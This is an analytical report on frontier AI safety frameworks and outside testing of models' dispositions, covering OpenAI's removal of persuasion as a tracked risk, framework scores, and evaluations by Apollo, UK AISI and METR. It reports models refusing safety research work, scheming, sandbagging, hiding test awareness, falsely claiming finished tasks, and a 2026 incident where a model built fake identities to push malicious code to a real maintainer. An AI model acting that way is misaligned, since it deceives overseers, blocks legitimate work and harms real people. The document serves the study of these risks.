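OpenAI gave a reason for each move. It separated self-improvement from the rest of autonomy because it considered a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration of AI research a distinct danger that needs its own tests. It considered its analysis of the other autonomy risks too immature to track them. For nuclear weapons, it cited classified expertise and physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

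For research categories, OpenAI still promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where it can. Persuasion didn't get even this status. The 2023 persuasion category had included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. OpenAI now mentions deception under undermining safeguards and social engineering under long-range autonomy, but it dropped the broader question of how far a model can change what the public believes and does.

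### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI used to rate persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could replace. A low-risk model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a medium-risk model matched a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. A high-risk model had the influence of a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI also worried about cost, since a model can produce content at its level of persuasiveness for almost nothing.

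No rating came close to the top of this scale. OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium and, later in 2024, rated o1 medium. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that GPT-4o's label combined a low-risk result for voice with a text result that "marginally" crossed into medium. OpenAI allowed itself to release medium-risk models, so neither rating prevented a release.

In the revised framework, OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures that would replace the category: the Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI also said it would continue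 to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect users emotionally.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It did not say which of these five criteria persuasion fails. Severity does not convincingly explain the removal, because OpenAI's definition had barely changed. In 2023 it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe harm or death to "many individuals". The 2025 version keeps the financial figure and replaces "many" with thousands. OpenAI had described critical persuasion as a weapon for controlling nation-states, which would surely meet either definition.

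Persuasion doesn't obviously fail the "net new" test either. Propaganda is old, but OpenAI counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not achieve it at the same scale or cost. A better objection to tracking persuasion is that the risk is hard to measure. OpenAI had run persuasion experiments with thousands of participants, but an experiment with a few political articles can't show whether a model could swing an election.

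The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, since people can change their minds and governments can answer propaganda. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls this the only technical explanation its author could find for the exclusion. It objects that the harm could be reversible in theory but not in practice, because a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it, or even convince them that it was not very persuasive.

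This objection is weak for a model that writes decent opinion pieces, which is roughly what OpenAI had measured, but much stronger for a model at the critical level. A framework for preparing for future capabilities should be judged mainly on its higher levels, so I find OpenAI's explanation incomplete.

 

### The argument over the change

A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to stay anonymous, told Fortune he thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through terms of service (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping someone build a chemical weapon. Persuasion can also be beneficial. For example, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

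Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue, but offered no evidence. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. This is a good argument for testing persuasion on vulnerable groups, though not necessarily for including it in a category that covers only mass harm.

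Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it. Persuasion was GPT-4o's highest-rated category, which gives her worry some support. But OpenAI kept biology and cybersecurity on the list as models improved in both, and it gave self-improvement its own category.

The argument for relying on terms of service is weaker for open-weight models, a point none of these critics raised. OpenAI can investigate misuse only where it can see how people use a model, and it can't see this for an open-weight model like gpt-oss, which it released four months after the revision. Before that release, its experiments in training the model for harmful uses concentrated on areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

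### Whether persuasion lost an outside test

In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations in the tracked categories, including persuasion, by either reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. In the framework's first worked example, a new model reaches high risk in persuasion, OpenAI adds safeguards, and an outside audit confirms that the risk has fallen to medium before release. OpenAI added a condition: "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

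There is no public record of an outside organisation carrying out such an audit for persuasion. Individual experts had looked at misinformation, but METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o for other risks. The American and British institutes' joint report on o1 has no persuasion tests either. After the revision, Microsoft included persuasion in its broad review of GPT-5, though OpenAI published no score. The revision therefore removed an internal duty and a promise of outside audits, but it apparently didn't end any outside testing that was already taking place.

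OpenAI had committed to internal testing throughout training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It would also test versions trained specifically for misuse, and it would not release a model whose risk stayed above medium after safeguards. Its sample tests included checking whether a model could get people to donate money or install a browser extension, and whether it could persuade OpenAI's own employees to run code with a hidden backdoor or copy the model's weights.

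Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would stop assessing persuasion before release. An outside team that wants to test it now has no required internal result to check, and the public has no regular rating for comparing models. OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside review of the risks that stayed on the list. In 2023 it wrote that third parties "will" audit its evaluations, but in 2025 it promised outside capability tests only "when available and feasible".

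The other categories offer a further check on whether a place on the list brings outside testing. This table shows the organisations reported to have tested each risk for OpenAI:

| Risk | Change in April 2025 | Examples before | Examples after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Removed | None | Microsoft (GPT-5) |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked to research | None | None |
| Autonomy, including replication | Tracked to research | ARC (GPT-4), METR (GPT-4o) | METR (GPT-5) |
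| Deception | Moved from persuasion to research | Apollo Research (GPT-4o) | Apollo Research (GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra) |
| AI self-improvement | Became a separate tracked category | US and UK institutes (o1) | METR (GPT-5); none for GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category, but later no outside evaluator tested for it. Apollo Research continued to test for deception, although it was not a tracked category. The evaluators' specialities explain this pattern better than OpenAI's list of categories does. Similarly, Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, but both government institutes tested Claude for hacking in 2024.

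The list of risk categories still matters because it determines which gaps in testing count against a developer. A shorter list is easier to cover completely, and OpenAI can now leave persuasion untested without breaking its framework.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation category and other changes

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that only Google DeepMind's covered all four of the domains it looked for: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's decision shows that a large developer can fit manipulation into a framework for severe risks, though it doesn't prove OpenAI wrong. The EU's code of practice also lists harmful manipulation, so legal pressure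 may have contributed to the decision.

Outside evaluators appear to test this category, but the heading for these tests in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon doesn't name an organisation. Unnamed testers examined Gemini 2.5 Pro for "societal risk", which may or may not have included manipulation.

Google DeepMind made some of its other thresholds vaguer in the same revision. Its earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research. The new one refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Google DeepMind also merged two cyberattack thresholds into one. Outside evaluators therefore have one more domain to test, but less specific thresholds for some of the others.

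A company can also withdraw a promise of outside testing without changing its list of risks. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework promised that external red teams would test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report that by August this commitment was gone and xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

The best-documented changes of 2026 are more about how firmly companies commit themselves than which risks they list. In February, the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally, and Anthropic published a long explanation. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, which gives it a chance to explain which criterion persuasion fails to meet.

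### Exclusions with a stated reason

xAI justified leaving nuclear and radiological risks out of its Grok 4 tests by the restrictions on weapons information and the controls on materials. OpenAI relied on much the same facts when it moved these risks to a research category, but drew a different conclusion. It promised further research and consultation with US national-security officials, whereas xAI simply assessed the risk as low.

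xAI still instructs Grok 4 to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that xAI has a safeguard against an ability it has not measured. A refusal also does nothing to show what the model could do if someone got past it.

The Canadian developer Cohere leaves out nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because it considers the research on them immature, without clear accounts of how the harm would happen or established ways to test for it. This may justify working on other risks first, but it is not evidence that the omitted risks are small. Stelling and colleagues also criticise Cohere for not explaining what would change its mind.

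Even a poor reason is more useful than none, because other people can check it. A government laboratory could test xAI's prediction that restricted information keeps nuclear expertise out of a model. xAI gives no reason for omitting persuasion from its framework, so nobody can check its reasoning there. The company did test Grok 4's persuasiveness, though only against another AI model.

### How the twelve frameworks score

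Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, two of which are especially relevant to the choice of domains.

The first criterion, which makes up 5% of the overall score, is whether a company justifies its exclusions. To score highly, a company must either cover all the main risks in the research literature or give strong support for each omission. That support can come from published research, an openly described analysis of threats, or named outside experts.

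The second criterion is whether the company commits to having outsiders look for unknown risks before a model's release and describes their time, access, resources and expertise. This criterion counts for only 1.5% of the total, so a company that ignored both criteria would lose at most 6.5 percentage points.

| Company | Covers known risks | Justifies exclusions | Outsiders look for unknown risks | Overall |
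|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 24% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 8% |

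OpenAI has the best score for justifying exclusions, largely because it publishes criteria for tracking a risk. The researchers noticed that OpenAI does not explain why the excluded risks fail those criteria, a weakness that also affects its case on persuasion. Google DeepMind's score of 10% is harder to understand, because the company covers all four domains and breaks down the risk of losing control of a model, which seems to be one way to earn a high score in the study.

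Scores for outside searches are very low. Amazon got 10% for mentioning external red-teamers who provide "early insights into emerging critical capabilities", not for a definite commitment to look for new kinds of risk. OpenAI would have scored higher on identifying new risks if it had kept its 2023 work on unknown unknowns. Meta has a process for adding "entirely new risk domains" after release, but the process applies only when a model could enable someone to carry out an entire threat scenario.

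These ratings cover written commitments, not practice. OpenAI's individual red-teamers may well find unexpected risks, but that doesn't raise the company's score unless its framework promises such work. xAI's explanation for skipping nuclear tests doesn't count either, because it is in a model card. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, before the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, and the researchers disclose this connection.

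All twelve companies scored zero on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. The frameworks therefore gave no assurance that an evaluator who found an unlisted risk could tell the public about it.

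## Testing how models are disposed to behave

Since GPT-4o, Apollo Research has tested most of OpenAI's major models for deception, although OpenAI's framework does not require it. These tests concern a model's disposition, or what it tends to do when it has a choice. Dispositions are harder to measure than abilities, and a reassuring result is much harder to interpret.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

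Suppose a factory uses a model to prepare emissions reports for its regulator. An evaluator testing the model's capability would tell it to forge the measurements and see whether an expert noticed. An evaluator testing its disposition would give it real measurements that show the factory breaking the law, ask it to get the report accepted, and see whether it forged them without being told to. The model's skill at forging may not match how often it tries to forge.

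In principle, a capability test can set an upper bound on harm. If a model can't produce a convincing forgery even with good tools, many attempts and special training, it hardly matters what it tends to do or who is asking. A disposition test only samples the model's behaviour in certain situations, and the model may behave differently in others. For example, Apollo Research found that GPT-5's deceptiveness depended heavily on the goals in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. Giving GPT-5 one goal and telling it that nothing else mattered had a strong effect, so an evaluator who left out that statement would have measured a different disposition.

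In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish only a lower bound on a model's ability, not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has drawn out the model's best performance. In one benchmark, for example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

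A low score does not prove that a model is safe. Capability testers at least know how to make their tests stricter, by giving the model more tools, time, attempts and training, but disposition testers have to guess which of countless possible situations would bring out bad behaviour.

### Apollo Research's findings on o1 and Claude Opus 4

Apollo usually gives a model a simulated job and a goal. During the job, it shows the model that this goal conflicts with what its developers or users want, and gives it an opportunity to pursue the goal covertly. In December 2024 Apollo reported on six models, including OpenAI's o1, and found that several could scheme in this way when the instructions strongly pushed them towards a goal.

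Pushing the model strongly makes the test closer to a capability test, so runs without a strong push reveal more about its disposition. OpenAI's system card for o1 reports that the model still manipulated data in its own favour in 19% of those runs. This is a high rate for a model that nobody had told to cheat, though Apollo had designed the scenario so that cheating would help.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page that summarizes its work on each model, shows how the findings have changed:

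| Model | Date | Apollo's main finding |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Capable of basic scheming, and used it as a strategy |
| Claude Opus 4, early version | May 2025 | More strategic deception than any leading model Apollo had studied |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, early version | September 2025 | Some deliberate underperformance; strong awareness of tests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research |
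| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No formal assessment |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | May 2026 | Highest rate of test awareness Apollo had seen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | No evidence of substantially higher risk than earlier models |

The result for Claude Opus 4 had the clearest practical consequence. Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing the early version, and Anthropic released a later version that it said it had improved. However, Apollo's published finding covers only the early version, so the evidence that the improvement worked came mainly from Anthropic.

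Apollo's more recent conclusions are often comparisons between two models, like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol. These can reveal a sudden deterioration but could miss a gradual one over five or six releases.

Meta is also a new customer on Apollo's list. It reported no outside tests of Llama 4, but a year later Apollo tested its Muse Spark model for sabotage, covert actions and other signs of scheming.

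### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models and relaxed some safeguards on the models it shared.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. It found o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests.

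OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors and scheming. In the tests for factual errors, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more mistakes. Which behavior is better depends on how willing a user is to risk a wrong answer rather than get no answer.

A rival developer has the expertise and computing power that many evaluators lack, and it has little reason to be lenient. But it has a commercial interest in the result, and it may soon want lenient treatment in return. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results could not have affected the decision to release them. Each company had built its tests while studying its own models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses found only in the other company's models.

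Developers can test each other's public models without arranging an exchange. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations of misconduct by AI agents on models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. These tests give the public some outside evidence about companies that rarely name an outside tester. The evidence would be stronger if an organisation that does not sell a competing model repeated the tests.

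### The UK institute's tests for sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published one of the most detailed accounts of an outside test of how models are disposed to behave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage AI safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

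The test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model runs the evaluation of another. The evaluator model played the human user and invented the results of every command. The model under test worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers varied four features of the scenario:

- The purpose of the research. Some tasks were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics, while others might provoke resistance, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself.
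- The activity, such as writing training data or summarizing experiments.
- Whether the research would change the model under test or a different one.
- Whether the model worked alone or with a user.

An AI grader flagged a few runs as sabotage. The researchers read some of these and judged them all to be false alarms, usually because the model had a reasonable justification for doing the task imperfectly. They confirmed no cases of sabotage by any of the four models.

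The researchers had not set out to measure refusals, but they found that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. The models objected, for example, to reducing a model's autonomy or to taking part in their own training. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help one of the researchers format the text of the test scenarios. An open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, because the researcher knows about it and can use another tool. But refusals would still slow down safety work if they became common.

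The institute also tested whether its simulations were realistic. It collected records of its own staff using Claude for programming, ran the same tasks in the simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated version from each pair. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation was therefore quite convincing, but the models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios, mainly because the tasks were unusually sensitive.

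Souly and colleagues argue that this second kind of recognition may matter less, because a sensitive task that makes a model suspect a test would also make it suspicious in real use, so its behaviour might be similar in both. This is plausible, but it would no longer hold if AI companies began to give models such work every day, because the models would then have less reason to suspect a test.

The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this means little because the institute could read the Claude models' full reasoning and not GPT-5's. Comparisons between developers can therefore depend on how much access each one gave the evaluator.

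The researchers caution that they tested only one type of misconduct in a limited set of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research only under conditions they did not create. A later round addressed part of this problem, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. The institute showed newer Claude models work that already contained some sabotage, to see whether they would continue it. None of the models began sabotage unprompted.

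### Models that recognize a test

Apollo encountered a severe form of this problem when it tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. Apollo told the model that high scores might block its release or lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge, so a model that wanted to avoid these outcomes had a reason to answer badly. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task, so its answers showed almost no sign of sandbagging.

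OpenAI reports that Apollo then read the model's reasoning. Apollo found at least moderate signs that GPT-5.5 suspected its alignment was being tested in 52% of the samples with this incentive, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may be honest about its abilities, or it may have answered correctly because it recognized a test of honesty.

The contrast with 0% suggests that the model recognized the test from the incentive itself. This is a problem because a test for sandbagging has to include a reason to underperform. Apollo could make the incentive subtler, but the model might then miss it, and good scores would again be weak evidence against sandbagging.

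In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.

Models can behave differently when they think they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning. When they removed its thoughts about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Test awareness therefore made o3 look considerably better behaved than it was, though the original test was still useful because it detected plenty of misconduct.

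Written reasoning also shows only some of this awareness. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten test awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model wrote about it. A fall in written awareness could therefore mean that a model notices fewer tests or that its awareness has become less visible. Forkast, a news site, quotes Apollo making this point about GPT-5.6 Sol.

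In a June 2026 report on the same model, METR (2026) extended this worry to misconduct itself. If future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR could become more concerned, because the tests might have stopped detecting them. This position is reasonable only if evaluators have other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model and what happened when the developer's staff used it, because otherwise it seems no model could ever pass. METR had some of this evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI had told it about internal incidents.

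According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the model. Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model very often mentioned being in a test, and Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much. Its work is therefore not evidence that the model was aligned or that it was misaligned.

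Apollo was right to decline, because people could easily quote a weak pass, and it would then be hard to correct. The case also shows that counting outside tests from a list of evaluators can be misleading. Apollo had access to Opus 4.6 and worked on the right domain, yet the public got no outside finding from its work. Anthropic released the model without waiting for the further experiments.

### METR's review of a sabotage argument

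An outsider can also examine a developer's argument about a model's dispositions instead of running the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the best early example. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this might happen, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code, and bad advice to governments.

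Anthropic's argument rested on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Only the third claim concerns the model's disposition rather than its capabilities, so a mistake about its goals would not alone have overturned the conclusion.

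METR started in August 2025 with an unredacted draft of the report. METR also received an internal review by another Anthropic team, samples from Anthropic's alignment tests, and permission to discuss the early version of Opus 4 with Apollo. It then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which METR calls an assurance checklist. For example, Anthropic had to state whether any earlier version of the model had tried to make test results misleading. METR had asked OpenAI to do the same for GPT-5.

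Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for expressing bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. METR could not have settled the question by running the model, because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records.

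METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with some of the reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could have misaligned motives or recognize tests without revealing either in its written reasoning, so it considered Anthropic too confident in its alignment tests. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. An early draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant problems and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had improved its report.

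The review depended on Anthropic's honesty in several places. METR could not verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. It wanted to check Anthropic's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it interviewed only one before publication. It also could not publish the answers. METR did confirm that Anthropic's redactions were small and justified, and Anthropic made no changes to METR's text when checking it for confidential information.

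Reviewing a company's own risk argument is well suited to assessing sabotage, because an evaluator who runs a model for three weeks learns little about the company's monitoring or training. It is also easier for an outsider to do badly than testing the model. A reviewer who receives a polished argument may spend all its time checking the steps and overlook a way for the harm to happen that the argument leaves out. Some independent testing helps, and METR could draw on its own measurements of the length of tasks Claude could complete.

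METR used the same approach for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month that Apollo declined to assess the model. In the risk report that METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic claimed that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals, and cited external testing among its sources. Apollo's unfinished work can't have added much to that evidence. Someone reviewing the argument can notice a weakness like this, which a reader who sees only the words "external testing" would miss.

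### The July 2026 incident

Some of the most alarming evidence about how a model is disposed to behave came from a hacking test. In late July 2026, the UK institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. The models could use the internet to download tools, and staff had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were normal for a test of the most a model can do.

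UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts. The institute found no evidence that these actions harmed anyone, but it said human vigilance had narrowly prevented harm in several cases.

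The test was not designed to measure honesty or restraint. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. The institute had also not thought it necessary to tell the models to leave outsiders alone. The rate of nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave this way in an office. But the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't fully explain the behavior.

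Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", which suggests that it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access, and separately asked it about the situation.

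After the researchers added about four pieces of evidence that an attack would cause harm, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But it still attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section that told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

An evaluator who had only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would have received reassuring answers and missed this behaviour. Five other models also frequently attacked in conditions where they said that doing so would cause harm. This finding depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models, all from Anthropic.

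The researchers also found that Mythos 5 often relied on bad arguments. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. Anthropic found a similar tendency to dismiss evidence of being on the real internet in incidents from other cyber tests. It called this "biased reasoning" and said its earlier system cards had described milder forms. Anthropic's own disposition tests had thus detected the problem but not how serious it could become.

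As often happens, test awareness complicated the follow-up. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Access to the models' reasoning mattered here too. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the institute's first account drew on summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning, written by a smaller model that at one point seemed to refuse to continue. For the later investigation, the researchers had the full reasoning of every model they analysed. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the day in October that the institute announced its findings. The institute also arranged for METR to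 review the case independently.

### Whether outsiders should test dispositions

The best argument for such tests is that, as models improve, evaluators can rule out fewer risks by showing that a model lacks the ability to cause harm. Once a model can do serious damage, its safety depends on whether it would try and whether somebody would stop it. METR could accept Anthropic's argument about Opus 4 partly because the model was unreliable at long tasks. Nobody could argue that GPT-5.3-Codex was similarly limited at sabotaging AI research, because it outperformed the humans Apollo had used for comparison.

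Testing a model's dispositions is more pressing when the model acts autonomously. If a human criminal is misusing a model, the developer can block that person's requests or close the account. But Mythos 5 had a legitimate task and chose a harmful way to do it, so a filter for malicious users would have found none. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) gives a related reason for the follow-up study, namely that people increasingly let models work on long tasks unsupervised.

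The main objection to these tests is that they can't establish safety. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a trap can expose a misaligned model, but a model that avoids the trap may just have recognized it. They are right, and the GPT-5.5 result shows that the worry is real. But the tests can still be very useful when they expose a problem. Apollo's warning about an early version of Opus 4 gave Anthropic a reason not to release that version, even though a good result would not have proved it safe.

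Developers can run disposition tests themselves and will probably always do most of this work. But a developer that sees its model fail a test will train it to do better, and the model may learn to handle that test without changing much elsewhere. Besides giving a second opinion, an outside evaluator can use scenarios the developer has never seen to check whether the improvement is general. Evaluators need to keep some scenarios private, because they lose this advantage if they hand them all over after each release.

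Outside evaluators also need more access to test a model's dispositions than to test most capabilities. They can usually tell whether a model hacked a computer by checking the computer, but they need the model's reasoning to tell whether a false answer was a lie or a mistake. Apollo wants evaluators to be able, at a minimum, to read the model's full written reasoning, examine its internal activity, test versions with fewer safeguards, and train the model further. It also wants them to have the same tools as the developer's staff for suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested.

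Apollo would benefit from these rules, since it would be among the first to receive the access, but its principle that outsiders should get whatever the developer's own testers relied on is still sensible. Commercial secrecy is an obstacle to some of this access, but less so when evaluators work on the company's premises or on systems it controls. Training information is easier to provide. A developer could answer METR's checklist in writing for every major model, and the errors this exposed at Anthropic suggest that the developer would learn from it.

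OpenAI's May 2026 playbook leaves open how outsiders should test dispositions, explaining that researchers do not yet understand how the software around a model affects the results. Software that lets a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves. The July incident supports this concern, because Mythos 5 went wrong during long and difficult runs but gave much better answers to short questions.

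The science is immature, as OpenAI says, but evaluators could already report which situations they tried, how often the model mentioned being tested, whether they saw its full reasoning, and whether the developer had trained the model on similar situations. They could also say publicly when they have no conclusion, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6.

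## Bias, wellbeing and other present-day harms

Outside evaluators who test a model's dispositions have mostly looked for deception and sabotage, but a model can also do harm by being too agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and encouraged bad decisions. Families have since sued AI companies, claiming that chatbots encouraged relatives who later killed themselves.

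Some critics think developers are too preoccupied with catastrophe to ask outsiders to test for harms like these. One of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 complained of "no discussion of how risks are chosen" and called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The complaint is largely right about the testing that developers invite, but less so about outside testing in general, because outsiders study many present-day harms without an invitation.

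### What developers and outsiders report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this subject. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models, and 248 later sources such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources. The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models.

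They looked for information on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- worse performance for some groups of people than for others
- energy use and carbon emissions
- privacy, including whether a model leaks personal details from its training data
- the financial cost of training and running the model
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

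Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. On bias, for example, a report scored 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 if the developer only said that it checks for bias, 2 if it gave a numerical result with little explanation, and 3 if it gave a result with enough detail for a reader to understand the test. For energy and money, the researchers adapted the scale to look for facts such as the hardware used.

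Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. Third parties scored higher in all seven subjects. In a statistical model, their estimated odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 100 times those of developers.

These averages probably exaggerate the difference. Reuel and colleagues searched for third-party work on each subject separately, and a paper that turns up in a search for bias tests will naturally cover bias in detail. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers. A developer's report covers a model as a whole, and it lost marks for each of the seven subjects it left out. Even so, an average below 1 means a typical developer offered at best a vague mention. Companies' release reports alone averaged 0.56.

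The table shows some of the developers' scores, averaged over all of their models in the study:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | Financial cost | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.0 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
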